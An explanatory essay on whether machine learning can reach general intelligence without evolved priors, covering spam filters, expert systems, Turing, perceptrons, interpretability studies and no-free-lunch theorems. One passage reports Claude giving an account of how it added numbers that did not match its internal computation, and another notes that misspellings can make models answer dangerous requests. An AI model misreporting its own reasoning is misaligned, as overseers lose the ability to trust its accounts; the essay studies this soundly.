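# Can learning machines become generally intelligent without what evolution gave to brains?

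## What is the dispute about?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers write a procedure for extracting patterns from data, so that a program learns its responses from examples instead of following instructions for each case. Critics of the field have long made two connected claims. The first is that a machine built on rules stays within those rules. The second is that people and animals cope with so many situations because natural selection gave their brains useful assumptions about the world, and that a machine that starts without those assumptions will remain a specialist. Together, these claims imply that more data and computing power will produce better specialists and not much else.

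The claim about evolution comes from a much older dispute over how much knowledge is innate. In Plato's *Meno*, a slave boy turns out to understand geometry that nobody taught him. At the end of the seventeenth century, John Locke compared the newborn mind to white paper and argued that everything in it comes from experience. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that virtually all modern observers accept that genes and experience work together. The open questions are how much a learner must have in place before experience starts and whether a machine needs the same.

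### Two spam filters

A rule-based system is a program whose designers wrote out its responses to situations. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described building one to sort his email and then replacing it with a program that learned. He spent about six months on the first approach, writing code that looked for individual features of junk mail. A single rule (if the message contains the word "click", treat it as spam) would have caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, while wrongly flagging 1.2% of his legitimate mail. Further rules helped for a while, but the last few percent of spam got very hard to recognise, and making the filters stricter caused them to reject more legitimate messages.

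For the second approach he took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and had a program count how often each word occurred in each pile. From the counts the program computes, for every word, a probability $p$ that a message containing it is spam. When new mail arrives, it picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

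The filter treats any message with $P$ above 0.9 as spam. Two words at 0.97 and 0.99 would together give 0.9997, while a word at 0.99 and another at 0.01 would cancel out to exactly 0.5. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages. Because he built the filter and these results come from his mailbox alone, they are weak evidence of how well it would work for anyone else. Graham was not the first to try this approach. His later *Better Bayesian Filtering* credits two papers from 1998, and the better of those two filters caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives.

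The example is useful because the filter's knowledge came from labelled mail. The filter gave a high spam probability to "ff0000", the code for bright red text on a web page, although Graham had written no rule about red text. The code turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. If spammers respell a word to get past a keyword rule, somebody has to write a new rule, but the counting program learns the new spelling from the next batch of labelled mail.

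Graham still built many of his own choices into the learning filter. He decided what counted as a word and chose to ignore word order. He doubled the counts from legitimate mail to guard against false positives, and he gave any word new to the program a probability of 0.4, a number he found by trial and error. A system's learning rule is the fixed procedure by which it changes itself in response to data. In Graham's filter, the rule is a few lines of counting and division. In a modern neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, it is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections in whatever direction reduces the error. So the learning filter also follows rules, but they are about counting rather than mail. The critics' first claim is plausible for the keyword filter, but it is much less obvious that it applies to a program whose rules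 concern only how to learn.

### Why hand-written expertise proved brittle

The suspicion of rule-bound machines comes in large part from expert systems, the most visible form of AI in the 1980s. An expert system holds a specialist's knowledge as a large collection of if-then rules. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked about the patient, matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (John McCarthy, 1984) reports that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored higher than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as high as specialists in bacterial disease.

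McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, nevertheless called such programs "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually gave no warning when a case fell outside it. If a user reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. McCarthy's explanation began with what the program could represent. It had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death. It also didn't represent patients in a way that let it compare them, which would have made it difficult to modify the program to learn from its cases. If a user entered a bacterium discovered after the programmers had finished, the program replied "unrecognized response".

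The other problem was maintenance. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which components each customer's order required. After seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. Its performance remained satisfactory, but Soloway et al. (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that engineers were finding it harder and harder to change. Wright (1993) ranked the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent as the system's most serious drawback.

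One response was to write down far more knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed to spend a decade encoding common sense and encyclopaedic knowledge by hand, so that a program could fall back on general rules when its specialist rules ran out. They had considered machine learning but judged that it failed to scale up because it lacked a large base of real-world knowledge, since "the more we know, the more we can learn." On their account, a poor learner needs a richer starting point. Evolutionary critics of machine learning hold a quite similar view, but they think natural selection gave brains that starting point.

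### What a learner brings to the data

Why should a learner need a starting point at all? The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, uses a school puzzle: what comes next in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula

$$2x + \tfrac{4}{3}(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$$

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four places, since the long product is zero at each of them, and then gives 42 for the fifth. The four numbers cannot rule this formula out. Only a preference for simple formulas can do that, and the preference has to come from somewhere other than those four numbers.

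A prior is whatever makes a learner favour some explanations over others before it has seen the data. Machine-learning researchers also call this "inductive bias", where "bias" doesn't imply unfairness. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins adopt this definition and then broaden it. Graham's 0.4 for unseen words is a prior, and so is his decision to ignore word order. A prior can be in the learning rule, in the format in which a system stores what it learns, or in knowledge that somebody gave the system at the start.

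An evolved prior is a prior that natural selection put into an animal through its genes. Zador imagines a fruit-eating species that evolves a tendency to look for trees, which is an evolved prior. Each animal must still find out where the fruit groves lie in its own valley by within-lifetime learning, meaning a change in its behaviour through its own experience. Marcus cites a count of over two dozen senses of "innate" in the literature and chooses "acquired independently of learning". In this sense, an innate trait may develop after birth, so long as the animal does not learn it from experience of the thing in question. Marcus also insists that innate equipment can include ways of learning as well as knowledge, and forgetting this causes a good deal of confusion.

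Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Graham's spam filter used some 8,000 labelled messages. He remarks that a person hired to throw out his junk mail would have little trouble with the job, and that person presumably would not need to see thousands of examples first. This is a large gap in sample efficiency, but it does not show that the person's advantage evolved. Spam is too recent to have shaped human evolution, and the new employee has learned since birth how to read, what salesmen are like and roughly what a programmer's correspondence looks like. To credit evolution, one would have to ask what made that earlier learning possible.

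### Two meanings of "general"

General capability means both competence at many kinds of task and the ability to quickly learn tasks for which nobody prepared the system. A system can have one of these abilities without the other.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, contrasted what a mind already knows with what it can learn. He said the phrase "artificial general intelligence" arose as a reaction to programs that could beat the world chess champion and do nothing else. Then came pretraining, the first, broad phase of training a model, usually on very large amounts of text or images, which improved a model at more or less everything at once. People came to picture general intelligence as a finished system that can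 already do everything. Sutskever observed that humans don't meet that standard, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by continuing to learn. He has in mind a machine like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little so far but could become a programmer or a doctor. Patel restated this as the difference between a mind that knows how to do every job and one that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed.

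The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also treats learning as the better measure. Its page *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* compares two newcomers to a town, one who memorises the route to each shop she needs and one who studies a map. The memoriser may well be faster on her usual trips, but she is stuck when she has to go somewhere new, while the map-reader could find her way anywhere and even help design the streets of another town. On this account, generality comes in degrees. Nobody yet has a mature formal theory of it, which is a reason for everyone in the dispute to be more cautious. A system trained on an enormous range of material could perform many tasks very well and still be slow to learn anything outside that range.

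Zador argues that what people demand of an intelligent machine "is not general at all" but a rather specialised set of things that humans happen to do well. If people use "general" to mean "human-like", it is much easier to argue that a machine would need human-like foundations.

### The argument from evolution

With these terms in hand, the critics' second claim can take the form of an argument with four premises.

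1. No learner generalises without a prior.
2. Evolution gave biological minds strong priors that fit the world well.
3. General intelligence depends on such priors.
4. Machines lack them, and cannot get an equivalent at feasible cost.

Therefore, learning machines will stay narrow.

The first premise does little to support the conclusion by itself, because Graham's filter has a prior and so does every other learning program that works. The third premise is stronger than it seems, because the conclusion follows only if general intelligence depends on such priors in any possible mind, not just in the minds that evolution happened to produce. By analogy, birds have feathers, but aeroplanes fly without them. Zador considers this comparison and uses it to support the opposite view, noting that an aeroplane is faster than any bird but cannot dive into the water and come up with a fish. The fourth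 premise combines an observation about present machines with a forecast about what engineers could ever have the resources to do. Someone who rejects only the forecast need not accept the conclusion.

None of the best-known parties to the dispute holds all four premises. Zador and Marcus are the leading defenders of the view that innate structure of the kind evolution supplied is indispensable. They accept that priors are needed, that animals inherit rich ones, and that human-like intelligence depends on something similar. But they reject the forecast, because both want engineers to build such structure into machines. Both were writing in 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were widely used, so some of Zador's examples of what machines cannot do are out of date, but his reasons for thinking that animals rely on innate wiring do not depend on those examples.

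In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use ever more computation outperform methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. He never mentions evolution, so readers have to infer his position. He would build in only the "meta-methods" that let a system discover the world's complexity for itself. This is compatible with the first premise and implies nothing about what animals inherit. But it counts against the idea that general intelligence needs many built-in assumptions, and against the forecast that machines could not feasibly acquire what they need.

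Sutskever grants that evolution probably gave people a lot of help with vision, hearing and locomotion, so he accepts the second premise for those abilities. He denies the third because people also learn mathematics and programming well, and neither existed for nearly all of our evolutionary past. He suspects that humans "might have just better machine learning, period". He thinks machines can probably acquire this better learning too, though he allows that it would be harder if neurons do more computing than researchers suppose.

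Sutskever and Zador disagree about what kind of prior evolution supplied, which is a narrower dispute than it first appears. If people do have a better learning rule, it presumably came from evolution too, and it would count as a prior under Mitchell's broad definition. Zador expects most of the inheritance to be brain wiring suited to the tasks an animal's ancestors faced, and he says he doubts that nature's secret is an undiscovered learning algorithm. Sutskever guesses that, for the skills that matter most here, people inherit a way of learning that works on nearly anything. The difference matters in practice because researchers might find one good learning rule by ordinary ingenuity, but they would have to get a large body of specific assumptions from brains, from data or from a great deal of search.

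## Can a machine that runs on fixed rules do things its rules never specified?

The critics' first claim, that a machine built on rules stays within them, is much older than machine learning. Ada Lovelace made a version of it in 1842, in a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The mathematician Alan Turing replied to her at length in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he also described a kind of machine to which her remark doesn't obviously apply.

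### Turing on Lovelace, traffic lights and children

Turing granted that Lovelace had seen nothing to suggest that a machine could originate anything. But Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states. So if any such machine can think for itself, the Analytical Engine could have too.

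Another version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He expected critics to reply that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine, and he didn't think his answer would silence them. But he also attacked an assumption behind the objection, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. People who know the rules of chess still lose games, which is evidence against this assumption. If it were true, a programmer who wrote a machine's rules would already know what the machine was going to do.

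A related argument holds that people can't be machines because no set of rules could say what a person should do in every situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at red and another to go at green, but these conflict if a fault makes both lights show at once. Turing agreed that no set of rules could cover every such case, but he thought the argument confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A person can be aware of a rule of conduct such as "Stop at red" and act on it, while a law of behaviour such as "If you pinch him he will squeak" holds whether or not he has ever thought about it. A system could obey complete laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct. Failing to find such laws is also weak evidence that they don't exist. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone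 to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that at that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might produce a program that could pass for a person in conversation, if they never had to throw anything away. So he proposed to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. But he allowed that the machine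 might have a complete system of logical inference built in. He taught one child machine a few things himself, but thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing admitted that a learning machine may seem paradoxical, because its rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so should never change. He answered that learning leaves those rules fixed and changes less fundamental ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel, presumably meaning that Congress can pass and repeal laws for two centuries under much the same procedure for making them. He added that the teacher of such a machine will often have very little idea of what is going on inside it, so he found it strange to insist that the machine does only what we know how to order it to do.

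### Three things people call rules

Turing's answer works because "rule" has more than one meaning here. A computer has instructions, such as "add these two numbers and store the result", and never departs from them unless the hardware fails. A learning system also has a learning rule, which usually stays the same throughout training. Its designers wrote both the instructions and the learning rule. After training, the system's behaviour also follows regularities they didn't write, such as treating bright red text as a sign of spam. These regularities depend partly on the training data.

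The perceptron, a very simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, is small enough to show this by hand. Suppose one has to sort mail using three features: whether the message contains the word "click", whether it contains red text, and whether it contains the word "lunch". Each feature $x_i$ is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each has a weight $w_i$. The perceptron adds up the weights of the features that are present and outputs "spam" if the total is above 0.5. After each message it compares its output $\hat{y}$ (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate) with the correct label $y$, and changes its weights by this learning rule:

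$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + 0.6\,(y - \hat{y})\,x_i$$

Let the starting weights be 0.2 for "click", 0 for red text and −0.4 for "lunch". A message arrives with "click" and red text. Its score is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, so the perceptron lets it through, but the user marks it as spam. The error $y - \hat{y}$ is 1, so the weights of the two features that were present each rise by 0.6, to 0.8 and 0.6. The weight for "lunch" stays at −0.4, because that feature was absent. One message has changed how the perceptron handles several others:

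| Message contains | Score before | Score after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "click" and red text | 0.2 | 1.4 | spam |
| red text only | 0 | 0.6 | spam |
| red text and "lunch" | −0.4 | 0.2 | legitimate |
| "click" and "lunch" | −0.2 | 0.4 | legitimate |

The perceptron now rejects a message whose only feature is red text, but it accepts one that combines red text with "lunch" and doesn't contain "click". No programmer specified this behavior, and no message in the training data had red text alone or red text with "lunch". If the user had marked the first message as legitimate, the same learning rule would have left every weight unchanged.

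The fixed part still limits what the perceptron can learn. Suppose the right policy were to reject a message that has exactly one of "click" and red text, but accept a message that has both or neither. Each weight would have to be above 0.5, while their sum would have to be 0.5 or less. No such weights exist, so the perceptron couldn't learn this policy from any amount of mail. A network with an extra layer of units can represent it, so the limit comes from the perceptron's design and doesn't apply to learning machines in general. Critics are right that designers determine what a system could possibly learn, but how much that matters depends on how wide that range is.

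The best-known early demonstration came from Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, who reported in 1959 on a program that learned to play checkers. It scored positions by adding up weighted features of the board, and it adjusted the weights by comparing its score for a position with the score it got from looking several moves ahead. Samuel supplied the rules of the game, a sense of which direction was good, and an incomplete list of features that he thought might matter. He didn't supply the weights. After eight to ten hours of playing time the program played better than he did. If a program could only do what its author knew how to order, this couldn't have happened, since Samuel did not know how to play that well. But he did choose the features, so a good deal of his understanding of the game was in there from the start. (AlphaZero, decades later, did without such a list.)

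### What do trained networks acquire?

It is easy to see what a perceptron with three weights does by inspecting them. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, has billions of weights, and finding out what regularities they produce takes research. Arithmetic is a convenient test because a network might either memorise the answers to particular sums or acquire an algorithm, like the column addition children learn, that works for numbers of any length.

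In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked inside four language models and found neither a general algorithm for arithmetic nor memorized answers. They gave each model short problems like "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer shifted a lot, the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, the components identified this way reproduced 96% of the full model's performance, and in the later layers about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

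Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded to features like whether the first number was even. Many neurons each make some set of answers slightly more likely, and their combined effect favours 158 most, though no single neuron computes it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their sorting procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of heuristic.

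To check that these heuristics were producing the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. On problems where that heuristic should apply, accuracy fell by an average of 29% from a starting level of 95%, and it fell less on other problems. A partial loss is expected because several heuristics contribute to every answer. The model also made mistakes that a correct implementation of column addition would not make. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristics on average than the ones it got right, but the heuristics' combined push towards the correct answer was weaker.

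The models in this study read any number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single unit, so they never received the separate digits that column addition needs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that results might differ for models that read numbers digit by digit. The researchers also chose the categories of heuristic themselves, by looking for patterns that people can recognise.

Anthropic's researchers reached a compatible picture of addition in 2025 using a different method. *Circuit Tracing* describes this method, which replaces parts of a model with more interpretable components and then traces the computation through the replacement. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is about 92. A parallel pathway determines that the answer must end in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these give 95. But when the researchers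 asked the model how it got the answer, its response described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

The pathway for final digits is also active in text that contains no explicit sums. The same component that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" became active when the model was predicting the next entry in a table of astronomical observation times, and again when it was predicting the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers swapped in the component for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the final digit of 9 + 9 = 18. So a heuristic can be useful across tasks that look unrelated to a human reader. These are only a few cases, though, and a substitute model only approximates the original.

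Other networks learn a complete algorithm. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to add whole numbers, and verified its method thoroughly enough to claim no known failure modes. They designed the model to be verified, and it only had to do addition. A general language model's training data has arithmetic scattered among everything else the model has to predict, and a set of rough methods may be good enough for that. What a network learns seems to depend a lot on what its training rewards. No designer wrote the heuristics or the steps of the algorithm into the weights in any of these cases, so they all count against the claim that a machine's behaviour stays within its written rules. A better version of the critics' worry is that a bag of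 heuristics will probably extend less far beyond the training data than an algorithm would.

### Can networks work out rules from examples?

Arithmetic appears throughout the training data, but Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used a task in which the rule is new to the learner. The learner has to work out from sets of labelled examples which coloured shapes a made-up word like "wudsy" applies to. Of the 112 hidden rules, 34 needed only *and*, *or*, *not* and the exclusive *or* ("blue or small, but not both"), and the other 78 concerned relations between objects ("the same shape as a yellow object"). The human results came from an earlier experiment with about 22 people per rule.

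In the last quarter of the examples, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of objects correctly on the simpler rules, compared with 93.2% for people, and 73.7% on the relational rules, compared with 79.2% for people. Gemma-7B, a much smaller model, scored 84.0% across all the rules, about the same as people (83.5%). An earlier study had found that GPT-4 was well below human accuracy on the same task. Loo and colleagues suggest that different prompts or unannounced updates to the model may explain the difference.

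High accuracy doesn't prove that the models found the rules, so Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 state its rule each time. Its labels agreed with its stated rule about 96% of the time, but by the end its stated rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of the simpler rules. A program that searches explicitly through logical formulas and predicts human behaviour well did so for 82.4%. On the relational rules, GPT-4 never stated an equivalent rule, and its final statements didn't mention relations between objects. They mostly combined features of the objects that had been positive so far.

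When the true rule was "circle and not blue", for example, GPT-4 stated "(green or yellow) circle". The two are equivalent in the task, which has only three colours, but a purple circle would fit the true rule and not GPT-4's. A system could therefore do very well on everything it has met and then go wrong on the first thing outside that range. Nobody knows how often people state rules that fail in this way, because the earlier experiment didn't get usable statements of the rules from its participants. Agreement between a stated rule and a set of answers is also weaker evidence than it seems that the system used that rule. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 gives the right answer, 95, but doesn't describe how Claude did the sum.

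*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider evidence on three abilities that cognitive scientists have long taken as signs that the mind manipulates symbols by rules: combining familiar ideas in new ways, producing an unlimited range of new sentences, and learning from few examples. The paper concludes that neural networks now show all three to a comparable degree when researchers hold them to the standards they apply to people. Even for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure that appeared in no sentence of its training data. But misspellings or changes in capitalisation can still make models respond unsafely to dangerous requests, which would be odd if they followed a general rule about danger.

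The review also gives the other side some support, because the networks that show these abilities learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all of which people produced using rules. One could say that the machines got their rules from people, but schoolchildren also learn long division from people, and we usually still credit them with being able to do it. Networks may need a great deal of rule-governed material before they behave this way, and Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether there's another route.

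### The engine block and the coconut

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) makes a careful case that algorithms can't escape what their designers put in. It argues that general intelligence depends on spotting affordances, the things an environment offers an agent for good or ill, such as a step that lets it climb or a locked door that keeps it out.

An engine block is made to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinder bores can hold wine bottles, and one of its corners can crack a coconut. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance or deduce one from another, since a good paperweight only has to be heavy while a good coconut-cracker needs a hard edge. An algorithm, they say, can only deduce. It needs an ontology, a stock of objects, properties and permitted operations that somebody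 defined beforehand, and anything new it produces recombines that stock. Lego bricks similarly allow a huge number of constructions, but a person with sticky tape and a cutter can make things that no list of the ways bricks fit together would contain. They conclude that organisms can go beyond a predefined stock in this way and algorithms can't, so no algorithm will ever have general intelligence, even if it controls a robot.

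This seems right for programs with a hand-written set of concepts. A planning program would find the coconut trick only if someone had entered that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hard, sharp things break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. McCarthy had made a similar complaint about MYCIN, which had no entry for death.

Roli and colleagues anticipate the reply that modern networks learn their own concepts. They answer that such a network still has an implicit ontology in the constraints of its algorithm and training set-up, and that designers still choose the measure of success. But this changes the meaning of "ontology". In the planning program it was a list of concepts, and a missing concept put a solution out of reach. In a language model, designers fix something more like the set of all possible strings of text, which includes "crack the coconut on the engine block"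 and every other use that anyone could describe. A robot's designers fix the set of movements its motors can make, but human muscles also allow only certain movements, and that doesn't stop people from finding new uses for things. Either implicit limits of this kind rule out novelty for organisms too, or the argument applies only to the planning program and not to networks that learn.

The fact that nobody can list the uses also doesn't show that no algorithm can find them. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet a finite grammar can generate any of them. Roli and colleagues would need an example of a discovery that no algorithm could make, and they don't give one. They accept that one can always extend a formal model to cover a new behaviour, but object that the process never ends. But a learning machine works by extending its model in response to new cases. Turing's answer to his paradox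 applies here too, because the fixed rules specify how to revise the model and don't need to specify what the revisions will be.

The perceptron above gives different outputs for the same message before and after training. It is a counterexample to another premise of Roli and colleagues, that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and nothing it does comes from its own history. An informal LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, includes the same reply about language models, whose weights and running context record what has happened to them. One could count the whole history as part of the input, but then one should count an animal's history as input too.

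The part of the argument about goals is harder to dismiss. An organism has to keep making and repairing itself, so some things are good or bad for it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while algorithms do neither. Designers do choose what a network's training rewards. But whether a machine has its own reasons to want a coconut opened is a separate question from whether it can find a way to open one. The robot in Roli and colleagues' example already has the goal, and they still maintain that it can't find the way. Someone could believe that machines will never want anything and still expect them to solve problems that nobody prepared them for.

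It is unclear whether any observation could settle this question. Roli and colleagues point to simulations of digital evolution such as Avida, in which small programs compete and reproduce. These programs reach impressive complexity and then always seem to stop advancing. That fits their theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the simulated worlds are small. When a machine does something unexpected, they say that its designers had implicitly allowed for it, but one can say that afterwards about anything a machine does. They also take seriously the objection that no experiment may be able to tell real agency from good mimicry, and they defend their account mainly because it explains more about living things. That may be a good reason for a biologist to adopt it, but it is a weak reason to predict that a machine will fail at some task.

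Their robot does raise a real difficulty, though. It has a coconut and an engine block, but no information connecting the two. If it tries movements at random, one may bring the coconut against a hard corner, but nothing at that moment indicates that hardness matters and moving to the left doesn't. Several steps may have to go right before there is any sign of success. Roli and colleagues call this blind luck over an unknown time, and they're probably right about a robot that starts with no expectations. A person would try the hard, heavy object early on. The difference is in where they start looking, and a robot could in principle start in the same place, if its designers supplied that preference or it had learned it from breaking other things.

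## Can anything learn without built-in assumptions?

The first premise of the argument from evolution is that every learner, like the robot with the coconut, needs some expectations before it starts. This premise is close to a mathematical theorem, but people often think the theorem implies much more than it does.

### Eight policies that fit the same mail

Take the three mail features again: "click", red text and "lunch". Each is present or absent, so there are $2^3 = 8$ kinds of message. A policy marks each kind as spam or legitimate, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible policies. Suppose the user has labelled five of the eight kinds. Messages with only "click", only red text, or "click" and "lunch" were spam, while messages with only "lunch" or with none of the features were legitimate. Eight policies agree with all five labels and differ on the other three kinds of message (S for spam, L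 for legitimate):

| Unseen message | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "click" and red text | S | S | S | S | L | L | L | L |
| red text and "lunch" | S | S | L | L | S | S | L | L |
| all three features | S | L | S | L | S | L | S | L |

Of the eight policies, four classify any given unseen message as spam and four do not. The split would be even whatever the five labels had been. A sixth label would rule out four policies, and the other four would again split evenly on each of the two remaining kinds of message. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, make the same argument with bowls of oatmeal, which are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. After six bowls, someone who treats all the remaining possibilities alike still has no idea whether the seventh will be tasty.

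The perceptron from the previous section does make predictions here, because it can represent only 52 of the 256 policies. Of the eight in the table, it can represent A and C. Both reject a message with only "click" and red text and a message with all three features, so the perceptron will reject them too. But the five labels don't favour A and C over the other six policies. If the user wants to reject mail that has exactly one of "click" and red text, the right policy is F, and the perceptron will get both messages wrong.

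### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, which he called a no-free-lunch theorem. For two possible labels, let $F$ be the set of all ways of labelling the possible cases, and let $A$ be any learning algorithm at all. Then, for any training set that leaves some cases out,

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \mathrm{error}_{\text{unseen}}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

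The average gives every labelling equal weight, but the cases themselves may occur with any frequencies. The error counts only cases outside the training set, so a learner gets no credit for memorising. The equality also depends on scoring each guess as right or wrong, and it can fail with other measures of error. Wolpert's original theorem also covers labels that are partly random, by averaging over all possible label probabilities.

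One can check a small version by hand. Suppose someone predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier mornings went. There are eight possible histories, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald count 128 possible prediction methods. Each method, including always expecting the opposite of yesterday, is right every time in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one.

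Wolpert's favourite illustration involves cross-validation, a common way for scientists to choose between learning methods. They hold back part of the labelled data and pick the method that does best on it. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he imagines a scientist who picks the method that does worst. Averaged over all possible labellings, this scientist does as well as one who picks the best. Wolpert admits that it's difficult to produce a case where picking the worst method wins, although the theorem guarantees that there are as many of these cases as ones where cross-validation wins, weighted by the size of the win.

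Premise 1 needs only a weaker result, which doesn't involve averaging. Any fixed procedure that turns data into predictions does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is the valid lesson of the theorems. Zador cites no-free-lunch in roughly this form and adds that every learning model must contain restrictions on what it can learn. Learning does require a prior, but it is less clear whether the prior has to be a restriction.

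### How a prior saves data

Bayes' rule gives the exact contribution of a prior. If $P(f)$ is the probability that a learner gives to policy $f$ in advance, and $P(d \mid f)$ is the probability of the observed labels $d$ if $f$ is correct, then its probability after seeing the labels is

$$P(f \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid f)\,P(f)}{\sum_{g} P(d \mid g)\,P(g)}$$

If the user never mislabels anything, $P(d \mid f)$ is 1 for the eight policies in the table and 0 for the other 248. With equal priors, each of the eight ends up with probability 1/8, and every unseen message still has a 50% chance of being spam. Suppose instead that the prior makes policy A, which rejects anything with "click" or red text, ten times as likely as each of the others. With the same labels, A ends up with probability 10/17 and the other seven with 1/17 each, so the probability that a message with "click" and red text is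 spam is 13/17, or about 76%. Unlike the perceptron, this learner still gives policy F a nonzero probability and could adopt it after more mail.

A standard bound shows how much data a stronger prior can save. In *Machine Learning*, a chapter of their textbook on data science, Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan consider a learner that chooses from a finite class $H$ of hypotheses. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every hypothesis in $H$ that fits all $m$ training examples has a true error rate below $\varepsilon$, provided that

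$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof starts with a hypothesis whose error rate is at least $\varepsilon$. It makes no mistake on one random example with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and none on $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $|H|$ such hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them makes no mistake on all $m$ examples is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The formula gives the $m$ at which this last bound falls to $\delta$. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the learner will meet later.

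Suppose a filter checks messages for 100 features and rejects any message that has at least one feature on some list. There are $2^{100}$ possible lists, and with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, about 1,450 labelled messages are enough to learn the right one. If the engineer already knows which 20 features could matter, there are only $2^{20}$ possible lists, and about 340 messages are enough. Each halving of the number of possible lists reduces the requirement by about 14 messages. Without the engineer's knowledge, the filter can still learn the right list, but it needs about 1,100 more messages.

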